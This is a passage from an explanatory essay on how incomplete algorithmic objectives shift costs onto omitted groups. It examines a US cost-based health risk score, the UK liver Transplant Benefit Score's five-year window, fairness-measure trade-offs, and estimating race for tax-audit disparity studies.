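# Measuring who bears the costs when an AI system's objective leaves out a group

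## What an incomplete objective is and how its costs reach a group

An incomplete objective is a goal for an algorithm that leaves out some of the outcomes or people the algorithm affects. This problem arises wherever an organisation has something scarce to hand out, such as care places or donor organs, and ranks candidates by a number calculated from records. The records often don't include what the organisation wants to know, so developers use the closest measure they do include. For instance, one US health risk score predicted patients' costs instead of how much care they needed. The omitted group is the people whose needs, benefits or losses the goal counts too little or not at all.

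Leaving a group out of an AI system's objective does not by itself harm the group. Any harm, and its size, depends on how the records affect people's lives.

### From target to outcome

Developers train an algorithm to predict or maximise a recorded quantity, called the target or label. The algorithm gives each person a score, which is its estimate of the target. Staff or software use the scores to make decisions, typically by giving places to the highest scorers until the places run out. The outcome is what then happens to each person, whether or not they got a place.

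Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) drew this chain as a causal diagram in *Ground(less) Truth*, with separate boxes for the outcome decision-makers care about and the proxy recorded in the data. A proxy is a measurable stand-in, such as re-arrest for reoffending, loan default for creditworthiness, or supervisors' reviews for job performance. The diagram also has arrows from the decision to both boxes, because the decision can affect both. For example, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise her costs while improving her health, so a later model that learns from costs could rank her as needier even though she is healthier.

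The target an algorithm is trained to predict can leave out a group if the records capture less of that group's need than of other people's. Patients who live far from a clinic may go less often and so have smaller bills than equally sick patients who live nearby. An algorithm that ranks patients by predicted bills could rank the distant patients too low for how sick they are, even if it predicted the bills perfectly.

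It can also drop out because the target stops counting too soon. The UK offers many of its donor livers by a Transplant Benefit Score, which NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that runs the scheme, defines as a patient's estimated five-year survival with the transplant minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Years after the fifth add nothing to either term. Imagine a patient of 30 who would live 3 years without a new liver and 35 with one, and a patient of 65 who would live 1 year without and 12 with. Over a lifetime the younger patient gains 32 years and the older one 11. Inside the five-year window the younger one gains 2 and the older one 4, so the older one goes first. (The real score works with survival probabilities and not with fixed dates of death, but the cut-off acts in the same way.)

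Something like this seems to happen in practice, though the cut-off may not be the only reason. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, wrote that some younger patients appear unable to get a transplant however ill they are. According to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system saves lives. The evidence that it saves lives is mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) gives the share of adult patients who, within a year of joining the list, died on it or left it because they had deteriorated. That share was 10% to 11% in the years before the scheme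 began in 2018 and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. These figures pool adults of all ages, so they could fall while the youngest patients did worse.

An AI system can harm people it never scores. A recommendation algorithm that ranks posts by expected clicks has a target for each user and each post. If the ranking spreads misinformation, the harm also reaches neighbours and voters who have never opened the app and have no row in the training data.

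### Why objectives are incomplete, and when that does damage

Economists and lawyers dealt with this problem long before computer scientists did. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goal a designer writes for an AI system with a contract between an employer and a worker. Its example is a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. Contracts have gaps because people cannot think of every contingency, drafting costs money, courts cannot verify some facts, and the parties sometimes mean to renegotiate later. The paper finds a counterpart to each of these reasons in the design of AI goals and concludes that misspecified goals are routine and largely unavoidable. AI goals also lack the body of law and custom that fills gaps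 in human contracts, and which lets a worker know without being told that rotten peas are unacceptable.

They count "others affected by the agent's behavior" among the people whose values matter, alongside the designer and the user, and they treat unfairness in algorithms as a case of the same misalignment. They also note that even a perfect market, the ideal that economists measure against, maximises a sum in which people are weighted by what they owned at the start, so someone who begins with little gets little weight.

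An incomplete objective might still be good enough, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when it is not. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which all draw on one limited resource. The AI system maximises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. While an omitted attribute is above its lowest possible value, the system can raise the proxy further by moving some of the resource from that attribute to one the proxy includes. So if the system settles at all, it settles with every omitted attribute at its lowest possible value.

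Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Total value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is at 5. Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, a total of 18, and no attribute can fall below zero. Optimising a proxy made of revenue plus engagement raises the proxy from 6 to about 14.1, with those two at 7.07 each and the others at zero, but lowers total value from 18 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the example for every pair of attributes, and in each case optimising the pair ended in a loss.

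Their main theorem is stronger, but it requires many assumptions. If they hold, optimising the proxy eventually reduces the value the person gets to any given level, however low, or below it.

- The proxy never changes, omits at least one attribute, and rises with each attribute it includes.
- The system keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.
- The attributes compete for the shared resource, and true value rises strictly with every one of them.
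- The states that are both affordable and at least as good as any given level form a compact set. Roughly, go far enough in any direction and the world becomes either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its floor.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* objects to the last two conditions. Floors may be high enough to prevent the harm, and the compactness condition excludes every measure of value that has a worst possible level, even though proxies can clearly do damage in such cases too. Neth's weaker condition is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that any achievable world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. If this holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves things worse than they were. The weaker condition is more plausible, but the result, like the original theorem, describes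 the long run and not how quickly the harm occurs.

Neth also points out that the attributes can stand for the well-being of different people, so the theorem about forgotten values also applies to forgotten groups. In his small example, 2ˣ + 2ʸ may not exceed 20, and neither x nor y can go below zero. If x and y are the well-being of two people, maximizing a proxy that counts only x leaves x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If both people began at 3, the total has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If both began at 2, the total has risen from 4 to 4.25, and an evaluator who looked only at the total would report a small success even though the second person's well-being had fallen to 0.

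Including every group in the objective is not enough either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, a restaurant system values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some proxies that increase with both, the highest-scoring plan sacrifices satisfaction completely. The researchers prove that such proxies exist but do not establish how often training would produce one.

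How much of this applies to a hospital's risk score is debatable. The theorems fit a recommender that adjusts itself every day much better than a score that ranks patients once for a fixed number of places. Omitted patients lose places under such a score, but nothing drives their health to a floor. The theory is therefore more useful as a reason to look for losses than as an estimate of their size. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system can do good if it holds the omitted attributes constant, or if the designer keeps revising the proxy. Neth replies that these remedies require someone to measure the omitted attributes, and that designers usually use a proxy because those attributes are hard to measure. His fallback is to stop when things overall start getting worse, but protecting a particular group would require monitoring that group's outcomes in the same way.

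### Two people and one place

A group can be included in the objective but count for too little, and two people are enough to show this. Ana has a need of 5 and Ben has a need of 4. A care programme has one free place, which would meet the whole need of whoever gets it. Ben's records are complete, but Ana's capture only 75% of her need, so she scores 3.75 to Ben's 4 and he gets the place. Ana would have got it if her records had been complete. Compared with that outcome, she loses 5, Ben gains 4, and together they are worse off by 1.

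An evaluator could report four different things. The first is a gap in scores, since Ana's is 1.25 below her need and Ben's matches his. The second is a gap in decisions, since Ben has a place and Ana does not. The third is a causal effect on outcomes, meaning the difference the choice of target made to how each of them fares. The fourth is a loss of welfare, which is 1 if a unit of benefit counts the same for both and some other number if the evaluator gives them different welfare weights.

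None of these can be used to measure the next. If the records had captured 85% of Ana's need, her score would have been 4.25, which understates her need but is still high enough to win the place. She loses the place only when the share drops below 80%. A gap in decisions has no effect on anyone's health if the programme does not work. The 156 extra days that younger liver patients waited are also a gap in decisions, and we cannot tell from them how many of those patients died or grew sicker as a result.

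Most published measures assess the early part of this chain. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI systems from 257 computing papers in *Measuring What Matters*. Of the fairness measures, 87.5% assessed the model or its output. Across the whole collection, they found many measures with little connection to where people experience the harm. Their search ended in early 2024, so newer work may be somewhat better.

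Causal effects and welfare losses also have to be measured against an alternative. The figures above, including Ana's loss of 5, use complete records as the comparison. But the realistic alternative might be a caseworker who cannot tell Ana and Ben apart and in effect tosses a coin, which would give Ana 2.5 and Ben 2 on average. Or the alternative might be no programme at all.

| The algorithm compared with | Ana | Ben | Total |
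|---|---|---|---|
| A target that records all of Ana's need | −5 | +4 | −1 |
| A caseworker who tosses a coin | −2.5 | +2 | −0.5 |
| No programme | 0 | +4 | +4 |

The agency that runs the programme can accurately quote the bottom row, and Ana's lawyer the top one. Which row to use depends on the decision. Someone choosing a target should compare targets, someone thinking of replacing caseworkers should compare with caseworkers, and a funder may care most about the bottom row. Neth similarly distinguishes the loss relative to the best achievable state from the loss relative to the status quo. In his example with both people starting at 2, the proxy falls about 2.4 short of the best achievable total but still beats the status quo by 0.25. The liver dispute is partly about which comparison to use. The before-and-after figures compare the score with the scheme it replaced, while a complaint about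 the five-year window compares it with a score that nobody has used.

### Calibration and error rates

Two measures of fairness come up in almost any evaluation of a score. Calibration across groups means people with the same score have the same average outcome, regardless of group. Error-rate equality means that among people with the same actual outcome, the algorithm is wrong equally often in each group.

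A score usually cannot meet both requirements, though both seem like minimum ones. Suppose a score for an illness takes two values, 80% and 20%, and is accurate in two towns of 100 people each. In Northtown 50 people get the high score and 50 the low one, so 40 + 10 = 50 are ill. In Southtown 20 get the high score and 80 the low one, so 16 + 16 = 32 are ill. A clinic that treats everyone with the high score misses 10 of Northtown's 50 ill people (20%) and 16 of Southtown's 32 (50%). It also treats 20% of the healthy people in Northtown but only 6% of those in Southtown. Where an illness is more common, accurate scores have to be higher on average, and they are higher for healthy people too.

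Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this holds generally. They used a broader form of error equality, which requires the average score to be the same in both groups among people who have the condition, and also among people who do not. A calibrated score can meet this requirement only if the groups have equal average outcomes or prediction is perfect. A score can come close to both calibration and error equality only if one of those two cases nearly holds. The dispute over COMPAS, a US tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, had this form. Its critics showed that Black defendants were more likely than white ones to be wrongly labeled high-risk, while its defenders showed that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

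Both measures also use the recorded outcome as the truth. A score that matched Ana's and Ben's records exactly would count as a perfect prediction and pass both tests, even though a quarter of Ana's need would still be missing.

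## Check whether the target leaves out part of a group's need

A score can match its target perfectly even when the target leaves out a quarter of someone's need, so comparing the score with the target won't reveal the gap. An evaluator needs a second measure of need that wasn't used in training, and has to compare it across people with the same score. The test has five steps.

1. Obtain the scores, along with each person's group and later records.
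2. At equal scores, compare the groups on the target.
3. At equal scores, compare them on an independent measure of need.
4. Retrain the algorithm on other targets and leave everything else unchanged.
5. Fill the same number of places with each version and see who gets them.

Comparing groups on the target and comparing them on need reveal different faults. If R is the score, Y the target, N need, and A and B the groups, calibration on the target means that both groups have the same average target value at a given score, or E[Y | R, A] = E[Y | R, B]. If this fails, the algorithm predicts its target badly for at least one group, and better data or a better model may be enough to fix it. If it holds but E[N | R, A] is larger than E[N | R, B], group A has greater average need than group B at the same score, and the fault is in the target rather than the predictions.

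Ana scored 3.75 on the target but had a need of 5, while someone with complete records and the same score has a need of 3.75. More generally, if the records capture a share s of a group's need, a score of r means a need of r/s, so the people with the thinnest records have to be the sickest to reach a given score.

### A US score that predicted costs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, applied all five steps to a commercial US health risk score. Health systems use such scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, these scores cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

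The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Outsiders usually fail at the first step because the companies that sell these algorithms keep them private. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the inputs, the target and the patients' later records. Their main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White with no other race or ethnicity, all of them insured.

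The score was good at predicting cost, which was its target. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only costs might have noted that the score slightly underestimated them for Black patients, but would have approved the algorithm.

The comparison on need gave a very different result. The researchers measured need mainly by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had about a quarter more conditions than White patients with the same score.

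Black patients had to be sicker because less money was spent on their care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. The difference was still $1,144 after also adjusting for which illnesses patients had.

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20) but only 12% more spending ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Their average score was higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th, so someone who looked only at average scores could have wrongly concluded that the algorithm slightly favored them.

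Obermeyer and colleagues discuss two likely reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients can struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work even when they have insurance. Relations between patients and doctors may also matter. In one trial that randomly assigned patients to doctors, Black patients took up more preventive care when the doctor was Black. The hospital's data cannot show which explanation is right, but the test does not depend on the answer. If equally sick people generate different bills, a model that predicts bills accurately will give biased estimates of how sick people are.

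### How many places the target cost

The researchers estimated the effect on places in two ways and got very different results. In the first, a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients the hospital would identify automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, which is 288 more places for Black patients out of every 1,000.

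This probably overestimates what a better score would do. The exchange runs in only one direction, so a sick White patient below the line never replaces a healthier person above it. It also uses the conditions patients turned out to have, which would not be available to any score in advance.

The second method was to change the prediction target. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, without race, on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

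| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions raises the Black share from 14.1% to 26.7%, or 126 more places per 1,000. This is less than half the 288 from the simulation, but it is the better guide to what a hospital could achieve, because hospitals could run this model.

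In the table, the patients chosen for their conditions account for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those chosen for their predicted total cost, so the switch makes an insurer worse at finding its most expensive members. The difference in avoidable costs is much smaller, at 18.2% compared with 18.7%. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care-management programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and do not reduce every kind of spending. If so, avoidable cost is closer to the programme's purpose than total cost is, and using it as the target would already raise the Black share of the patients chosen by half.

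The same swap is possible wherever an organisation records more than one outcome, including for scores used to choose tax returns for audit or families for child-protection investigation.

Doctors could have corrected the score, since they considered everyone above the 55th percentile, but they barely did. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Enrolling people at random from the same score bands, at the same rates, would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients predicted to have the most conditions within each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors closed about a tenth of that gap, and even this may be chance (p = 0.83 for the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%). Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient belonged to, so the figures don't measure doctors' judgement alone. Still, they suggest that an organisation should measure what its reviewers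 change before relying on them as a safeguard.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the company that made the algorithm, which repeated the work on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the company then changed only the model's target, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they planned to develop better health measures together for a future version.

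We treat the 84% figure with some caution. The new target includes a measure of health, and success was judged by a count of health conditions, so the two probably overlap, which may account for part of the figure. Checking the new scores against blood tests would have been a stricter test.

### Diagnoses, need and benefit

The count of chronic conditions is not a fully independent measure of need, because it relies on diagnoses, which people get by seeing doctors. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker, although they had more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). If some of their illnesses went unrecorded, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than one condition.

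In that case the finding of bias still holds, but the remedy is weaker. A model trained on diagnoses would have a milder version of the fault in the model trained on costs, and 26.7% would be too low.

Physical measurements partly address this worry, since a high blood sugar reading does not depend on whether a doctor has recorded a diagnosis of diabetes. At the same score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier trials and long-term studies to convert these gaps into differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar.

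Even so, laboratory results exist only for people whose doctors order tests. If doctors tended to test Black patients only once they were visibly ill, the gap in blood sugar would look larger than it is. The result is convincing because the diagnoses and several different measurements agree, and it is hard to think of one recording habit that would bias all of them in the same direction.

The programme could also distort the comparison, because high scorers are more likely to enrol. If enrolment quickly improved their health, their later records would understate how sick they had been. The researchers ran several checks for this and found no sign of a large effect.

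A harder problem is that the sickest patients may not gain most from extra care. Health systems assume they do, which lets them make a simple forecast of who will be sickest instead of answering the difficult question of how much the care would help each patient. Suppose a care programme has one place left. A woman with six chronic conditions already sees specialists every month, and the programme would save her one day in hospital a year. It would save four days for a man with three conditions and uncontrolled diabetes. Ranking patients by their number of conditions would give her the place, even though he would benefit more.

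The same applies to groups. Changing the target from cost to conditions moves 126 of every 1,000 places and brings places closer to need, but it could either reduce or increase hospital days. If each patient who gains a place avoids three hospital days and each patient who loses one would have avoided two, the change prevents 126 hospital days per 1,000 places. If those numbers are reversed, it adds 126 hospital days.

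There is some reason to expect the programme to benefit Black patients, because extra nursing can improve poorly controlled blood pressure and diabetes, and Black patients had more of both at every score. But Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure the programme's effect on either group. They established that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same priority. How much health Black patients lost as a result depends on how the programme affects the people enrolled in it.

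### What the UK liver score counts

The UK's Transplant Benefit Score is meant to rank people directly by benefit, measured as the five-year survival they stand to gain from a transplant. Its formula is public, so outsiders can test it much more easily than the American score. An evaluator can invent two patients who differ in one respect, enter both, and compare the results.

Patients can do this too. As Narayanan and colleagues recount from a *Financial Times* investigation, Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, asked the health service how the score worked, and it repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She learned how much age mattered from a web calculator built by a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, and his team.

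A 2024 modelling study made the comparison systematically, using synthetic data and data from 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 were equally ill by the severity scores used in Britain, the United States and the Eurotransplant countries of continental Europe. Both groups had a median of 56 on the British score, UKELD, which combines a few blood measurements. Their predicted survival within the five-year window was as follows:

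| Median days within five years | 60 or over | 25 to 49 | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 | 26 |
| Without a transplant | 263 | 861 | −598 |
| Gain | 1,336 | 712 | 624 |

The gains in the bottom row are differences between medians, so they differ slightly from the study's reported median scores of 1,317 and 706. By either measure, the older group scores almost twice as high.

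Of the 624-day gap, 598 days (96%) come from the middle row, because younger patients can expect to live longer without a transplant. Only 26 days come from a difference in survival after a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85% of recipients survive for five years, so almost everyone's expected survival with a transplant within that window is about 4.5 years. Because this figure varies so little, it has little effect on the ranking. A score designed to measure benefit therefore mostly measures need, in the sense of who will die soonest without a liver.

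With a transplant, both groups already reach 86% to 88% of the five-year maximum of 1,826 days. The two groups would tie on lifetime benefit if the younger group's gain after the fifth year exceeded the older group's by 624 days, or about 1.7 years, and any larger difference would reverse their order. Gain here means the time patients live past the fifth year with a transplant, minus the time they would have lived past it without one. A difference of 1.7 years is small for people whose ages differ by at least ten years, and often by thirty.

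This evidence is weaker than the American comparison in one respect, because UKELD does not include age. A 65-year-old may be closer to death than a 35-year-old with the same blood results, so equal severity scores do not prove that the prediction is wrong. Narayanan and colleagues accept that younger patients are more likely to survive five years without a transplant, but they object to the target.

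Some of the study's results are still hard to defend. Older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer even with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the waiting list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which means very urgent disease. The American and Eurotransplant schemes did not prioritise by age.

The developers chose five years because data were readily available for that period but not for longer follow-up. But NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a methods paper for updating the score, acknowledges a lack of real data beyond two years for one half of the subtraction, survival on the waiting list, because few patients are still waiting by then. The statisticians filled in the rest with a simulated survival curve based on other registries and known data.

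The sickest patients tended to leave the waiting-list data early by getting a transplant, which can make survival without a transplant look better than it is. The original model gave extra weight to some of the remaining patients to correct for this.

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response, seven patient organisations ask for more emphasis on life years beyond the fifth, noting that more data exist now than when the scheme began. This should be feasible for survival after a transplant. Survival without one will stay uncertain however long the registry runs, because patients keep leaving the list when they receive a transplant or die. A lifetime score would have to rely on assumptions about survival without a transplant, but a rough estimate of the later years may still be better than counting them as zero.

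The score has also had a fault in its predictions rather than its target. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease. This lowered the patients' chance of an offer, because the score predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant. The effect was a factor of about 2.1 for a small tumour and 1.5 for a large one.

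During the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06). Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the absurd result arose because the developers fitted separate models to cancer and non-cancer patients, who may have differed in other ways. The original waiting-list model for cancer was also based on only 660 registrations, compared with 3,859 for the non-cancer model.

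NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022, and in April 2025 the patient organisations were asking whether the change had worked for people with cancer. New estimates can correct a prediction like this one but not the five-year limit, because even a perfect forecast of five-year survival leaves out what happens after the fifth year.

### The defence of the liver score and its review

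The scheme's defenders can point to fewer deaths on the waiting list. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, simulated three ways of ranking patients: by survival on the list, by survival after a transplant, and by the difference between the two. They judged the options on waiting-list deaths and life years, and ranking by the difference came out best. In the first two years of the real scheme, waiting-list mortality fell (p < 0.0001), patients lived longer after joining the list (p = 0.005), and survival after transplants did not get worse. Some of the paper's contributors designed and oversaw the scheme, but the Edinburgh modelling study, which criticises it, also credits it with reducing short-term deaths on the list.

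According to the same modelling study, the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients and evened out mortality across the age range, which is the best argument for the age effect. If older patients had been dying on the list more often, giving them more livers corrected an imbalance. A doctor who wants everyone on the list to have the same chance of staying alive could see nothing wrong in the table above.

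We think the defence is good but incomplete. NHS Blood and Transplant gives the scheme two aims, which are to gain more life years from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. The five-year limit does little harm to the second aim but considerable harm to the first, because deaths at 30 and 65 count equally as deaths on the list, but someone who dies at 30 loses many more years of life.

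The early fall in deaths is also hard to credit to the score alone. The UK switched from offering organs regionally to offering them nationally at the same time, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the improvement. The gain also looks smaller over a longer period. Before the scheme, 12% to 14% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within two years of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Since then, the figure has been 9% to 14%.

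Critics have also overstated their case. A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had been allocated livers by the score in three years, and that another 285 had received liver-only transplants by other routes.

So about a third of these younger recipients got their livers through the score. We can't tell whether 133 is a fair number without knowing how many people of that age were waiting. The other routes also matter for any estimate of harm, because a young patient who ranks low nationally may still get a liver from a donor who died after their heart stopped. Hospitals allocate those livers without using the score, and they made up about a quarter of UK deceased-donor liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

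People on the list care about quality of life as well as survival. The patient organisations' response includes accounts from people who waited for years with constant itching, repeated infections or no energy to work. One, who received a transplant at 27, had planned how to end their life if things got worse. The score does not count relief from any of this. The organisations asked NHS Blood and Transplant to include quality of life, but acknowledged that it is difficult to compare across diseases. Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting life years for quality can push disabled people down the ranking.

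A patient group foresaw the age problem in 2015, three years before the scheme started, when it warned that a five-year cap would understate what younger people stood to gain. The statisticians later ran 14 simulations to update the score, but age was not among their primary outcomes, which were deaths and removals by type of disease, how often a cancer patient ranked first, and total life years. The simulations varied the patient data and the survival models but kept the five-year target, so they could not show how a longer window would affect younger patients.

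A formal review followed. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute in March 2025. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) records that by November the statisticians were working out the effects of the review's recommendations. Derek Manas, the organisation's medical director for transplantation, announced in its *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026 (Manas, 2025) that the committee had finished and that implementation would come next. The bulletin names Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 paper that exposed the cancer problem, as one of the two people leading the work.

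PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to the review, quotes recommendations that include a needs-based score that accounts for quality of life and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. Depending on how the team carries them out, these changes could help younger patients a lot without changing the five-year limit. If the team only removed age from the formula, a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old with identical blood results would get much closer scores, but the formula would still leave out the 35-year-old's extra decades of life after a transplant.

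## Estimate gaps when group membership is not recorded

Comparing two groups requires knowing who belongs to each. The hospital that used the US health risk score had recorded its patients' race, but many organisations have no such records. US credit card companies and car lenders must show that they don't discriminate by race, yet *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that they can only ask applicants to volunteer their race for compliance checks. Health plans can ask new members about their race, but not existing members. US fair-lending laws also cover religion and disability, which a lender has little reason to record. Language is easy to miss too, since someone who fills in a form in English may speak another language at home.

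The usual workaround is to estimate each person's group from details the organisation holds. This works tolerably well for some groups, but careless estimates can make a gap look more than twice its true size or hide it completely.

### A probability from a name and an address

The standard method for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines census figures on how common a surname is in each racial group with figures on where each group lives. For a person with surname s and neighbourhood g, Bayes' rule gives

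P(Black | s, g) = P(s | Black) P(g | Black) P(Black) ÷ [the same product for Black people + the same product for everyone else].

Suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, and Black taxpayers are four times as likely as others to have a certain surname and three times as likely to live in a certain neighbourhood. The odds that a taxpayer is Black start at 12 to 88. The surname raises them to 48 to 88 and the neighbourhood to 144 to 88, so someone with that surname who lives in that neighbourhood has a 144/232 = 62% chance of being Black.

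Multiplying the probabilities for surname and neighbourhood is correct only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group. The two probably are related, because relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

### Why picking the likeliest group distorts the gap

An analyst might classify the person with a 62% probability of being Black as Black. Chen and colleagues use a hypothetical lender to show how this kind of classification can distort the estimated gap. The lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points. An analyst who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's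 larger group would estimate rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

The errors don't cancel, because the disadvantaged people the analyst misclassifies are the ones who got loans. Counting each applicant in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of an advantaged person and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one gives the correct gap here, 40 points.

Both methods can overstate the gap. In a second example from Chen and colleagues, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of the advantaged group in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% and 20% in the poor one. Across both neighbourhoods, it approves 55% of the advantaged group and 45% of the disadvantaged group, so the true gap is 10 points. The analyst sees only that the lender approved 73 of 100 people in the rich neighbourhood and 27 of 100 in the poor one. Assigning each person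 to their most likely group gives a gap of 46 points, and weighting by probability gives 18.4.

No formula could recover the 10-point gap from those records. The gap would be 94 points in favour of advantaged applicants if approvals went to them wherever possible, and 14 points in favour of disadvantaged applicants if approvals went to them instead. Deriving such a range when the data cannot determine a single value is called partial identification. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that proxies alone usually cannot determine the gap. A useful range requires further knowledge of how membership, proxy and decision are related.

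### Two estimates that can bracket the truth

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) obtained a much narrower range in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They studied whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits Black taxpayers more often. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from first names, surnames and census areas of 600 to 3,000 people.

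Let bᵢ be the probability that taxpayer i is Black, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if not. The first estimate weights each person by those probabilities:

D_p = Σ bᵢYᵢ / Σ bᵢ − Σ (1 − bᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ (1 − bᵢ)

The second is the slope of a straight line fitted through audits and probabilities, with bars for averages:

D_l = Σ (Yᵢ − Ȳ)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²

Write D for the true gap in audit rates and B for whether someone is actually Black. If the probabilities are accurate, then in large samples

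D_p = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

D_l = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, Black people face more audits. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with higher estimated probabilities face more audits. When neither covariance is negative, the true value D lies between the two estimates, with D_p ≤ D ≤ D_l. When neither is positive, the order reverses to D_l ≤ D ≤ D_p.

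When the signs are opposite, both estimates err in the same direction. This happens with Chen and colleagues' second lender, where the true gap in rejection rates is 10 points, the weighted estimate is 18.4 and the slope is 115, which is impossible because a gap cannot exceed 100 points. The two formulas are therefore useless until someone has checked the signs.

That check requires data on people whose race is known. Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter registration records, which include self-reported race. Both covariances were positive (p < 0.01), for taxpayers as a whole and for those who claimed a credit for low-paid workers. The true gap in the matched data was 0.8 percentage points, and the two estimates were 0.5 and 1.1 after a correction to the probabilities. The covariances had similar signs in six other southern states, though the matches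 there were less complete.

### What the method found in US tax audits

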